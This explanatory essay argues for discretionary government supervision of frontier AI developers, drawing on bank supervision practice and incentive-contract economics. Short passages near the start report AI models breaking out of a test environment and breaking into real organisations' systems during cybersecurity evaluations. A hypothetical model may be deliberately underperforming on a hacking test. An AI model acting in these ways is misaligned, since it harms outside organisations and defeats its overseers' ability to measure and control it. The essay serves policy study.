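# Discretionary supervision as a way to reward AI safety effort that cannot be measured

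## What is discretionary supervision, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Under discretionary supervision, officials with inside access to a firm oversee it continuously and may act on their own judgment, beyond enforcing fixed rules. American bank examiners have worked this way since the nineteenth century, and nuclear regulators station inspectors permanently at power plants. Some researchers now want similar government oversight of frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models). They argue that some of the work that makes such a company safer does not show up in any metric, so a regulator who can enforce only measurable rules cannot reward it.

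Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, are subject to a law that requires a fixed set of tests before each release and a published report on the risks. Both pass the tests and publish on time, but each company's new model does much worse on a hacking test than its ordinary programming skill would suggest. Birch files the low score because it counts as a pass. Alder has researchers read the transcripts to find out whether the test was broken or the model deliberately underperformed. When they still can't agree, Alder delays its release for three weeks, while Birch releases its model without a delay. Alder also discloses in its risk report that staff mistakenly left a safeguard off for a month. Birch had a similar lapse but worded its report to avoid mentioning it.

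All of Alder's habits have real counterparts from 2026. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic went back through 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed. (The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic conceded that it could have reviewed its transcripts more thoroughly, so the episode is evidence of diligence and of a lapse at once.)

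In August, Anthropic published a risk report that disclosed a gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, the filters had not run on some 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

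Outsiders can praise a company's voluntary disclosures, but they have trouble grading them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming information "that it did not have to disclose", but only on the presumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't check that presumption from the published report.

### Why not write a better rule?

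Alder's habits are hard to write into law. If the law required developers to investigate anomalous results, someone would have to define an anomaly, and Birch could satisfy any definition by opening a file on each odd result and closing it the same afternoon. Giving companies credit for each problem they admitted would encourage padding, while deducting credit would punish Alder for its candour. A duty to delay "when in doubt" would bind only a company that admits doubt.

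Waiting to judge by results doesn't help much either. The economists Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend discuss their model of bank supervision in Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016). In their model, it is nearly impossible to tell from a failure alone whether a bank took too much risk or was unlucky, because a prudent bank whose supervisors did everything right can still fail. AI catastrophes would, one hopes, be rarer than bank failures, so there would be even less evidence to judge by.

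Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), draws the contrast with pollution. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a factory chimney and compare it with the legal limit. No agency can measure a bank's risk of failure, so a rule that allowed each bank a one percent risk would be unenforceable. Regulators use stand-ins that they *can* measure, chiefly the size of the bank's cushion of capital. The stand-ins can look fine while the thing they stand for gets worse: the three large American banks that failed in the spring of 2023 had, with one possible exception, apparently complied with the capital rules and other regulations for most of the preceding period. (They also had supervisors, who failed to prevent the collapse. So the example shows that measurable rules can fall short, and it does nothing to show that judgment fills the gap.)

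### The multitask problem

Incomplete rules may reduce the work they don't measure, which would be worse for a regulator than leaving that work unchanged. Economists call this the multitask problem: rewarding the measured part of a job pulls effort away from the unmeasured part.

The standard source, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and drop what the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression. The same problem arises in factories, where workers paid by the piece produce more pieces but neglect quality or the care of their machines.

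Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be on every other part that competes for the same time and attention. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage, even though some of the work can be measured well and the worker would respond to bonuses for it.

In the case of AI, the developer is the worker, and the bonus is whatever a regulator attaches to the required tests. If the regulator raises the fine for a missed test, a safety team with a fixed number of hours will spend more of them running and documenting tests and fewer reading transcripts that nobody asked about. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two solutions, and both look poor here. One is to weaken the reward for the measured task, which would mean weaker incentives to run tests that presumably catch real dangers. The other is to split the job,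 so that one person does the measurable work under strong incentives while a colleague does the rest for a flat wage. A developer can divide its staff this way, but its executives still set the budgets for both kinds of work, and the regulator's fines apply only to the measurable kind.

The argument assumes that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly work with the case in which an agent's burden depends only on total effort, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on another more burdensome. Safety work may not quite fit that case. A company that never ran the hacking test would have had no odd result to investigate, and to that extent the required tests lead to the work that no one measures. The theory doesn't determine how strongly required tests displace unmeasured work inside an AI company, which is an empirical question.

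### Observable and verifiable

The case for supervision is that a person in the right position can sometimes see fairly clearly what is impossible to write into a rule.

A fact is *verifiable* if someone can prove it to an outsider such as a court, so a rule or an enforceable contract can depend on it. For example, anyone can check that Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, so a law could fine a company for missing a publication deadline.

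A fact is *observable* if an informed insider, such as a supervisor, can see it, whether or not they could prove it to anyone else. One example is how candid Anthropic was in its August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public statement matched Anthropic's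 central estimate, so a court would struggle to call it false, but someone who has read both versions can form a sensible view of whether it was candid enough.

Part of the difficulty is secrecy. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A court could hear that evidence behind closed doors, but it would then have the harder problem of interpreting it. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so two competent people may weigh it differently.

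Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend build their theory of bank supervision on this distinction. They state that regulation needs verifiable information, while supervision needs only observable information. In a plainer account on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, they use the terms "hard" and "soft" information instead. The amount of capital a bank holds is hard information. Whether its executives sideline their risk managers in important decisions is soft information, which an examiner who spends enough time at the bank may well learn.

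### What supervisors have that other regulators lack

Discretionary supervision has two parts, which Wills calls information gathering and discretionary authority in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Supervisors routinely read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at every level, without first opening an investigation. They also have the authority to act on what they learn as they judge best, for example by raising a concern informally, demanding that the firm change a practice, delaying a product or, at the most severe, taking formal enforcement action.

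Access and legal power are each weak without the other. METR had deep access to Anthropic but no legal power over it. An official with legal power but no access would be guessing, and firms would rightly complain.

The familiar tools of regulation lack one or the other, at least in their pure forms:

- An official who enforces rules asks whether a firm has broken a requirement that somebody wrote down beforehand, whereas a supervisor can press a firm that has broken none.
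- A one-off audit compares a firm with a set standard at a single moment, after which the auditor leaves, while a supervisor stays long enough to learn what is normal there and what has changed.
- Licensing concentrates the regulator's power at a gate, such as the checkpoints before release that *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes for frontier AI, and supervision carries on between the gates.
- Liability brings in a court after someone has suffered harm and can prove who caused it; a supervisor can act on a worry.

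Governments usually combine these. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes a single authority that could demand audits, investigate on site and revoke licences. Tarullo acknowledges that bank supervision and enforcement have never been sharply separated, but he insists that supervision is "something more than enforcement".

Supervision is easy to confuse with broadly worded law, in which legislators write a principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") instead of a detailed rule. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain that specific rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle can cover what Alder does and Birch doesn't, but somebody still has to decide, case by case, who has lived up to it. Schuett and colleagues therefore pair their principles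 with close oversight by regulators and third parties. They assume that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate better than it can draft detailed rules for them. If that is wrong, they add, a more rule-heavy approach may be preferable.

### Four conditions

For a supervisor's judgment to reward the work that Alder does, four things have to hold together.

1. The supervisor can tell good effort from bad. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend allow for errors in both directions, a good signal from a bank in trouble and a bad signal from a sound one. If such errors are common, the rewards go to whoever presents best, and the multitask problem comes back in another guise, with companies moving effort from safety into impressing the examiner. There is some sign that well-informed reviewers can look past presentation. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*,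 which concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, the reviewers objected that the company's argument overlooked a possibility: AI might speed up research substantially well before automating it fully.

2. The supervisor has something worth giving or withholding. American bank regulators can hold up a merger because of doubts about a bank's management, and since mergers are urgent, Tarullo observes, banks may fix problems with unusual diligence around the time they apply for one. Attention is another currency. Federal Reserve examiners spend 66 percent more hours on a bank with a middling grade of 3 than on one with the top grade of 1, by the estimate on Liberty Street Economics. The economists read this as effort going where the risk is, though a bank may well experience it as a penalty.

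3. The supervisor keeps its word over time. If Alder owns up to a lapse and the supervisor, under public pressure, fines it for the admission, Alder's next report will be blander, and Alder can't sue over a broken understanding that no court could check. Supervisors can also go soft. Once a bank has taken its risks, harsh treatment may do more damage than it repairs, so leniency looks sensible at that point. Yet a commitment to be harsher than that would, as Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend point out, have given the bank better incentives beforehand.

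4. The law allows the supervisor to act this way. After 1863 the federal Comptroller of the Currency could urge a national bank to stop an imprudent practice, but if the bank refused, Tarullo recounts, the Comptroller had a legal answer only where the bank had also broken the statute, and the answer was to close it. Congress added milder weapons much later, among them cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and wider money penalties in 1978. The law also has to tolerate the judgment itself. A company under discretionary supervision can't know in advance everything its supervisor will want, and that sits awkwardly with legal certainty, the principle that those bound by the law can know beforehand what it requires of them.

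## How can a judgment that no court could check reward effort?

Most of the theory comes from economists writing about employers and workers. An employer, like a regulator, wants some work that it can't measure. It can base a contract on the part it can measure, or it can ask the worker to trust its judgment about the rest. Each approach can make the other less effective.

### The best bonus for the measured task

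Holmstrom and Milgrom consider only the contract. A worker splits effort between two tasks. The employer can measure one of them, with some error, and can't measure the other at all. It pays a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured work. In simpler notation than the original, the best bonus is

bonus = (m − s × u) / (1 + ρσ²h)

Here m is the value to the employer of slightly more measured work, u is the value of slightly more unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator only scales the bonus down. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk (ρ), the error in the measurement (σ²) and how quickly measured work becomes more burdensome (h). A cautious worker wants compensation for pay that depends partly on luck, so a bonus based on a noisy measure is expensive for the employer.

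The multitask problem appears in the numerator. Suppose an extra hour of required testing is worth 10 and an extra hour of reading transcripts is worth 15. If each hour of testing displaces forty minutes of reading, the numerator is 10 − (2/3 × 15) = 0. The best bonus for testing is then zero, even if the employer can measure testing perfectly. If each hour of testing displaced a full hour of reading, the employer would want to penalise testing.

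If testing instead makes reading easier, s is negative and the bonus should be larger than the value of testing alone would justify. Required tests might have this effect, but only if they lower the company's own burden. An odd test result that makes an investigation more valuable to the public but no easier for the company does not change s.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get their starkest result from home renovation. Contracts for it seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and anyone can check a completion date. Their explanation is that the homeowner also cares about courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without those, and the contractor's fatigue depends only on total effort. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then pulls all of the contractor's effort into punctuality, so the best bonus is zero even for a contractor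 who doesn't mind risk. (Commercial construction contracts often do reward timely completion. The economists suggest that commercial buyers are better able to specify quality and check it.)

A flat fee works here only because people do some work without extra pay. The economists assume that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point and, within that range, don't mind which task they do, so they will follow instructions. An AI developer whose staff care about safety may fit that description. If safety work is only a burden to the company, relaxing the rule on testing would reduce testing without increasing reading.

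They also point out that an employer can encourage a task indirectly by making the alternatives less attractive, which is why firms restrict side activities most tightly where they can't measure the main job. A regulator might similarly require a minimum interval between finishing a model and releasing it. Alder could then read transcripts during the interval without losing sales. So could Birch, but it could instead spend the time on marketing.

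### Promises that only the future enforces

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) allows pay to depend on the employer's opinion of the work. Their 1993 working paper begins with firms whose employees met the measures that set their pay in ways the firms hadn't intended. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers earned bonuses only if profits rose from the year before, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid in advance for services they hadn't yet received. At Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, workers earned piece rates, but in a typical year half their pay came from a bonus based on management's view of their cooperation, innovation and dependability.

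A bonus like that is part of a relational contract, an understanding that no court can enforce and that holds because both sides value the future relationship. Baker and colleagues model it as a game that repeats each period. The firm promises a bonus for a valuable contribution, and the worker chooses how hard to try. Trying harder makes a valuable contribution more likely. Both sides see whether the contribution was valuable, but by then the work is done, and the firm can save money by denying that it was.

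The firm's only reason to pay is that a worker it has cheated will never trust it again. It therefore keeps its word only if

V ≥ i × b

where b is the promised bonus, V is the firm's expected profit per period from the relationship, and i is its discount rate, the annual rate at which it marks down future money. Put differently, the bonus can't exceed the present value of all the profit still to come.

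In one of their illustrations, the ideal bonus is 1. The firm can credibly promise all of it at a discount rate of 5 percent, about 0.89 at 7 percent, and nothing at 10 percent. By their formula, as the discount rate rises, the largest credible bonus shrinks to about half the ideal and then drops straight to zero, because a smaller bonus would draw out too little effort to make the relationship worth preserving.

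*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) states the limit more generally. The gap between the highest and lowest discretionary payment can't exceed the present value of the future surplus, meaning what the two sides together gain by continuing instead of parting. Because this gap is limited, Levin finds that when effort is hidden, the employer should pay the full permitted reward for any result that points towards effort and withhold it for any result that points away. Intermediate payments would weaken the incentive. For a supervisor, this is an argument for a few treatment levels with real consequences over many subtle ones.

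### How better tests can undermine trust

A firm that breaks its promise may have something to fall back on. If it also has a decent objective measure, it can go on employing the worker under an enforceable contract based on that measure. Cheating then costs it only the difference between the two arrangements, and the condition for keeping its word becomes

(profit with promises and measure) − (profit with the measure alone) ≥ i × b

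As the measure improves, the left side shrinks. Baker and colleagues show that a good enough measure makes every informal promise impossible to believe, even promises that would have produced the ideal level of effort without the measure.

Their formulas allow a rough idea of the damage. Take the illustration above with a discount rate of 5 percent. With no objective measure, the firm can credibly promise the ideal bonus and earns about 0.063 per period. Now introduce a fairly good measure, with a distortion of 0.3 on a scale where zero is perfect. No promise is credible any more, the firm relies on the measure alone, and its profit falls to about 0.044. Its profit would be about 44 percent higher if the measure didn't exist. (Distortion here means how erratically the measure responds to useful work: on some days effort moves the number without helping the firm, and on other days it helps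 the firm without moving the number.)

A better measure can also strengthen the informal bonus. If the measure is too poor to run the business on, a firm that loses its workers' trust has to shut down. A somewhat better measure makes the relationship more valuable, but a firm that cheats would still have to shut down, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus. In an example with a discount rate of 8 percent, Baker and colleagues find that improving the measure strengthens the informal bonus until distortion falls to about 3.2. Further improvements weaken the bonus, and it disappears when distortion falls below about 0.9.

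A regulator's position looks closer to the destructive case. An agency that betrays Alder's trust can still fall back on its rules and required tests, so how much it loses depends on how good those are. If the tests are as weak as the one that both Alder and Birch passed, a regulator left with nothing else is badly off, which makes its promise to treat candour kindly easier to believe. Better tests would make the promise less believable. That wouldn't matter if they captured nearly everything that counts, because the regulator's judgment would then add little. The concern is tests that are good enough for the regulator to fall back on but still miss work like Alder's.

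### When the two sides disagree

In the basic version of that model, the firm and the worker always agree on whether the work was good. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) lets each form a separate opinion that neither can prove.

That makes honesty harder to secure. An employer that keeps every bonus it withholds has a reason to call all work bad. Lang (2023) quotes MacLeod's general point that no contract can draw out honest opinions if whatever one side loses goes to the other. An unfavorable judgment therefore has to destroy some value or send it to a third party. In a continuing relationship, a quarrel can destroy value. Workers who think they deserved the bonus may slack off, complain or leave, and that prospect discourages the employer from judging unfairly.

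Honest differences of opinion also cause quarrels. MacLeod finds that the best contract therefore pays more similar amounts for good and middling work than it would if performance were verifiable. It also relies on bonuses instead of the threat of dismissal.

Unlike an employer that withholds a reward, a supervisor that refuses Alder a faster approval doesn't keep what it withholds, so it lacks the usual motive for calling good work bad. But its officials may still judge too harshly to avoid blame if something goes wrong later, or too kindly to avoid an argument. The two sides would also disagree in good faith. Alder may regard its three-week delay as prudent, while the supervisor may think competent staff would have finished the investigation in one week. METR's reviewers found that much of Anthropic's confidential evidence had several plausible readings, so such disagreements would probably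 be common.

If the result about compression also applies to supervisors, they would single out the worst conduct and treat everyone else much the same. Birch might have to improve, but Alder would gain little by doing better than adequate work.

### A worked example

Whether a supervisor's judgment can get Alder to do the unmeasured work depends on whether the promised reward is worth the effort to Alder and whether the supervisor will keep its word. The numbers below are invented, and only the way they interact matters.

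Let c be what the work costs Alder in researchers' time and delayed sales, and let B be the value to Alder of the better treatment that follows a good verdict. The supervisor makes mistakes. It gives a good verdict with probability p if Alder does the work, and with probability r if Alder doesn't. Alder can expect pB − c from working and rB from coasting, so it works if

B(p − r) ≥ c

If c is $10 million and B is $15 million, whether Alder works depends on how perceptive its supervisor is. A perceptive supervisor recognises good work nine times in ten (p = 0.9) and credits Alder with work it hasn't done two times in ten (r = 0.2). The expected gain from working is then 15 × (0.9 − 0.2), or $10.5 million, which just covers the cost. With a less perceptive supervisor (p = 0.8 and r = 0.3), the expected gain is only $7.5 million, so Alder won't do the work unless B rises to $20 million.

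Only the gap between p and r matters. Overlooking good work does as much damage as being fooled by bad work, so judging everyone more leniently doesn't help if it raises r as much as p. When the gap is small, the required reward is impractically large. For example, if p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, B would have to be 100.

For the second question, assume that the supervisor sees Alder's effort perfectly. Alder has done the work, and honouring the promise now costs the supervisor k. This might be the criticism it will face for not fining Alder over a lapse that Alder itself reported. If it honours the promise, cooperation continues and is worth v to the supervisor each year, over and above what the rules would deliver anyway. The supervisor keeps its word if

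k ≤ [d/(1 − d)](v − k)

The right side is the present value of all the later years of cooperation, each worth v and costing k. The weight d equals δ(1 − q), where q is the yearly chance that new leadership ends the bargain. The discount factor δ reflects ordinary impatience, so at δ = 0.9 a benefit next year counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

With k = 4, v = 6 and δ = 0.9, the bargain holds if q is 0.25 and fails if q is 0.30. The table shows those two cases and three variations.

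| Case | k | v | q | Value of future cooperation | Does the supervisor keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 6 | 0.25 | 4.15 | Yes |
| Less stable leadership | 4 | 6 | 0.30 | 3.41 | No |
| Better tests to fall back on | 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 2.08 | No |
| Better tests, stable leadership | 4 | 5 | 0.10 | 4.26 | Yes |
| Costlier promise | 5 | 6 | 0.25 | 2.08 | No |

The condition simplifies to k ≤ dv, which holds up to a q of about 0.26. The bargain can therefore survive if a new leader abandons it once every four years on average, but not once every three. Leaders who honour the bargain don't count towards q, so an agency with strong internal norms could change its leaders more often than that.

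Baker and colleagues observe in a note that a chance of the game ending has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the example, impatience alone gives a rate of about 11 percent a year. Adding a q of 0.25 raises it to 48 percent, so officials who care a good deal about the future will behave as if they cared much less.

The third row shows the earlier result about objective measures. Better tests reduce v, because the agency would lose less by falling back on them, and at the original q the promise no longer holds. The last row links the two questions, because a supervisor who can't judge Alder's work accurately must offer a larger reward, and will often have to give up more to deliver it. Poor expertise therefore weakens the incentive directly, and may also make the supervisor's promises too large to keep.

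### How a regulator differs from an employer

An employer rewards workers with money, so each dollar a worker gains costs the firm a dollar. A regulator can offer lighter scrutiny, faster approvals and better ratings, so B and k can be very different, which can help. If a model is safe, approving it a month sooner might be worth a fortune to Alder and require the agency only to rearrange a few schedules.

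Lighter scrutiny is a more awkward reward. A supervisor who visits a firm less often sees less of what it does, so next year's judgment will be less accurate for the very firm that has earned the freedom to ease off. The law may also forbid some rewards, for instance by fixing the same review period for every firm.

The bigger difference is that a regulator doesn't own the gains. In the employment models, the firm doesn't cheat because the future profits are its own. When a supervisor's patience with Alder prevents an accident, the public benefits, and since the accident never happens, nobody thanks the supervisor. But if officials leave a confessed lapse unpunished and a newspaper finds out, they personally must explain themselves at a legislative hearing.

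So the relevant v is the value that officials themselves place on cooperation, whether out of commitment to the agency's mission, professional pride or concern for their reputations. It could be far below the value to society. Employers also have an advantage under Levin's limit. An employer and a worker can exchange money at the start of their relationship, so the limit depends on their combined future gain, however they divide it. Alder can't pay an agency to keep its promises, so the agency's stake has to be large enough on its own.

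A cheated worker can quit, but a developer that wants to keep selling in a country can't easily leave its supervisor. It can, however, stop volunteering information and answer only the questions it is asked. The harm to the supervisor depends on how heavily it relies on volunteered information. Strong powers to demand documents make its verdicts more accurate, but they also make its promises less believable, because it loses less if Alder stops cooperating. The gain in accuracy probably matters more when the supervisor starts out knowing little, though the models don't settle this.

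A developer may not know how much its regulator values cooperation. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) examines a relationship in which the party making the promises has private information about its alternatives. If that party also sets the terms, it is tempted to make its alternatives look worse than they are, so that it seems to need the relationship more, and then to break its promises after getting greater effort in return. Alder would face the same doubt about a new agency whose officials praise candour but also have reason to bring enforcement cases. It might sensibly admit to something small and see how the agency responds.

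Other firms may notice how the agency treats Alder. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied how industrial plants responded to environmental fines. They found that other plants in the same jurisdiction reacted nearly as strongly as the fined plant, and concluded that a single fine makes the regulator more credible with everyone. A reputation for fairness might spread in the same way. The agency would then have much more to lose by betraying Alder, because every developer would stop trusting it at once. But fines are public, while much of what a supervisor does for a diligent firm is confidential, so Alder's competitors may never learn whether the supervisor kept its word.

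### Repeated games and escalating sanctions

In the worked example only the supervisor is tempted to break faith, but in Scholz (1984), *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, both the firm and the agency are. A firm can accept flexible treatment and quietly evade its obligations, and an agency can welcome a firm's openness and then use what it learns to prosecute. In any single encounter, each side may do better by exploiting the other. If both do so, the agency enforces every rule to the letter and the firm does only what the rules strictly require.

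Repeated dealings between an agency and a firm can sustain cooperation even when no court could check the agency's judgment. Scholz uses evolutionary game theory, which tracks how well strategies do as they meet one another over time, and finds that cooperation requires an enforcement strategy that is "at once vengeful and forgiving". The agency punishes evasion, then resumes cooperation once the firm reforms. Firms must also care enough about future encounters to give up the short-term gains from evasion, and the available sanctions must suit the costs to both the agency and the firm.

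Forgiveness matters when verdicts are unreliable. In the model of employers and workers, one breach ends cooperation for good, which keeps the mathematics simple. A supervisor who followed that policy and judged Alder once a year would wrongly end cooperation with Alder after ten years on average if p = 0.9, and after five if p = 0.8. But with too much forgiveness, Birch could evade, apologise and evade again.

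The requirement that firms value the future enough may be hard to meet in AI. A developer that expects its next release to decide whether it survives has little reason to value good treatment three years from now. Scholz does not estimate how patient real firms are, but illustrates the model with hypothetical examples and leaves fitting it to actual regulators for later work.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, turn this kind of strategy into practical advice. They describe enforcement as a pyramid, with most of the work done at the base, where officials try to persuade firms to comply. If persuasion fails, officials send a warning letter, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspend or revoke the firm's licence. Officials move up the pyramid when a firm resists and back down when it cooperates. They argue that severe sanctions at the top let a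 regulator rely more on persuasion, because firms know they could face those sanctions if they keep refusing.

Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. A regulator that can only close a firm will rarely do so over a modest failing, and firms can work that out. The nineteenth-century Comptroller of the Currency lacked these intermediate sanctions.

A supervisor can punish poor effort by moving a firm up the pyramid and reward good effort by leaving it at the bottom. B is then what Alder would lose if the supervisor escalated. But the supervisor still has to judge which firms deserve to move up, and with no broken rule to point to, it can make the same errors as before. If it mistakes Alder's honest uncertainty for resistance, it will escalate against the firm it most wants to encourage.

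Small steps do have a clear advantage when leadership is unstable, because an agency gives up little by sending a warning letter. If the supervisor loses 1 instead of 4 by carrying out a threat, and the other numbers in the example stay the same, it will follow through even when q is as high as 0.8. But avoiding a letter by itself may be worth far less than 15. Most of the letter's force comes from the penalties that could follow, which depend on the agency still being willing to impose them.

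## How do bank supervisors judge what the rules cannot measure?

American bank examiners send far more warning letters than penalties, and much of what they criticise breaks no rule. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, justifies this by arguing that the rules on capital and liquidity (cash, and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash) are only proxies for the risk of failure, which no agency can measure. Supervisors are meant to notice when a bank meets the rules but runs more risk than the regulators intended to allow.

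### Protecting the surrogate

Tarullo's clearest example is the credit line, a bank's promise to lend a customer money on request. Under the first international capital rules, banks needed no capital against lines of up to a year, while longer lines counted at half their value. The minimum capital requirement was 8 percent, so a $100 million line to an ordinary company required $4 million of capital if it ran for thirteen months and none if it ran for 364 days. Banks responded by offering many lines that lasted just under a year.

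No bank broke the rule, but the zero weight came to cover a riskier set of promises than regulators had in mind. They had presumably chosen it from experience with a mixture of lines, some of them very short. Once the lines clustered at the long end, customers had more time to get into trouble and draw the money. The public couldn't see the change, but two supervisors at the New York Fed observed it and wrote it up.

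Regulators have since put a charge on every committed credit line. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" lines but informally promise to honour them. Banks don't formally report these arrangements, so a regulator needs people inside the bank to find them.

Capital rules can also miss risks when banks aren't evading them. The capital charge for a mortgage is based on the assumption that somebody competent checked whether the borrower could pay. Large banks are allowed to calculate some charges with their own risk models, which may be wrong. Before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank reported ample capital, partly because it didn't have to count losses on bonds it hadn't sold. Outsiders find a bank's loans hard to value, and bad loans can perform well until a recession. A bank can also move money into a new business much faster than a manufacturer can retool.

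Tarullo derives a limit on supervision from the same argument. Capital rules reflect a decision about how much lending to give up for safety. Supervisors should keep banks from eroding the level of safety that decision set, but they shouldn't quietly raise it. Where no rule exists, as with liquidity at many smaller banks, supervisors have to weigh lending against safety themselves. The limit works well for the 364-day line, because the rule's purpose is clear. It is less helpful to an examiner who thinks a bank's risk committee is weak, because nobody wrote down how good a risk committee the capital rules presuppose.

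The hacking test that Alder and Birch both passed is also a surrogate. But a capital requirement comes with an official view of how much risk is tolerable, while an AI supervisor might have no such benchmark.

### A year with the supervisors

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes the daily work of supervisors of the biggest banks. The six economists who wrote it worked at the New York Fed and interviewed their supervisory colleagues there in 2014. The paper describes their own employer's methods without assessing whether those methods work, and some details have changed since.

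At the start of each year, the team responsible for a bank identifies the bank's main risks and plans which to study in depth, leaving some time free for surprises. For the largest firms, a committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and revisits them twice a year. The supervisors don't share the plan with the bank, which makes it harder for managers to prepare only the areas that examiners will look at.

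In 2014 a team had 13 people on average, ranging from 9 to 21 depending on the bank. About nine specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity, typically also worked with each team. The senior officer dealt with the bank's chief executive and board, financial analysts met the chief financial officer, and business specialists met the heads of the divisions they followed.

Members must move to another bank after at most five years, so that they don't come to see things as the bank does. The senior officers had stayed about 2.3 years on average, which is a short time to learn a bank of this size and a problem for any informal understanding between the two sides. If every new officer disregarded the last one's promises, the yearly chance of a breakdown would be about 0.43, well above the roughly 0.26 that the bargain with Alder could survive. Senior committees partly protect banks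 from this, because they outlast any one officer and approve the ratings and the more serious actions.

Teams of supervisors used to work inside the banks, in separate offices with controlled access. For about a decade, supervisors of the largest firms spent about 90 percent of their hours on site. By 2014 the share had dropped to 55 percent, and the New York Fed was moving them back to its own building. Remote access to the banks' systems had made the move possible, and the Fed wanted supervisors to talk to one another more and to be more independent of the banks.

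Most of the routine work is meetings and reading. Some meetings have no fixed agenda, and supervisors use them to ask about recent decisions, with questions like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. They can ask for any report the bank produces, and are particularly interested in those its directors and senior managers receive, which show what the decision-makers knew. They can't study every report closely, so they look mainly for changes.

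When something looks wrong, the team investigates, either informally, with extra meetings and special requests for data, or through a formal examination. Teams often prefer to investigate informally because it is quicker to start. In a typical examination, the supervisors notify the bank and request information, write down the questions they mean to answer, test the bank's practices against its own policies or those of its peers, present their findings at a closing meeting and send a report. Examinations, informal investigations and cross-firm programmes together took up about 40 percent of the hours that supervisors spent on the largest firms in 2014.

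About half of the teams' work involved several banks at once. In a horizontal review, supervisors examine the same issue at a group of firms, so they can compare the firms with one another when no rule sets a standard. An examiner who has seen how eight banks check their risk models can better judge whether a ninth is careless.

Once a year the team combines its findings and proposes a rating, with written reasons. Other supervisors at the New York Fed review the proposal before the central committee makes the final decision. The committee usually considers all the largest firms together to keep the ratings consistent.

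### From a remark to a cease-and-desist order

Supervisors raise problems between annual ratings. The table lists the actions they can take, from mildest to most severe, and how many of each the New York Fed issued to its largest firms between January 2011 and November 2014. Eisenbach and colleagues rounded the counts to the nearest ten.

| Step | What it involves | Number issued | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
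| Remark or observation | Feedback to managers or directors | Not counted | No |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | The bank must correct a problem within a reasonable time | 1,340 | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank must act at once, because the problem is grave or it neglected an earlier warning | 160 | No |
| Memorandum of understanding or "4(m)" agreement | The two sides agree on repairs, often with restrictions in the meantime | 20 | No |
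| Formal order or penalty | A written agreement, cease-and-desist order or fine, with legal force | 20 | Usually |

A matter requiring attention (MRA) has no direct basis in statute. The Federal Reserve's authority to issue one rests on supervisory practice, which it has described in letters to its staff and the banks. A bank that receives an MRA normally responds with a plan, which supervisors review. They later check the work, especially whether the fix will last. If the bank does too little, supervisors can escalate, and they can skip steps if the problem is bad enough.

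This takes a while. The MRAs that supervisors had closed by late 2014 had lasted 1.4 years on average, and about half of those issued since 2011 were still open. They were also very common, at roughly a hundred for each of the dozen or so firms. A notice that every large bank receives by the dozen can't tell a board much about whether its own bank is better or worse run than its rivals. (Two of the federal agencies have since told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reported.)

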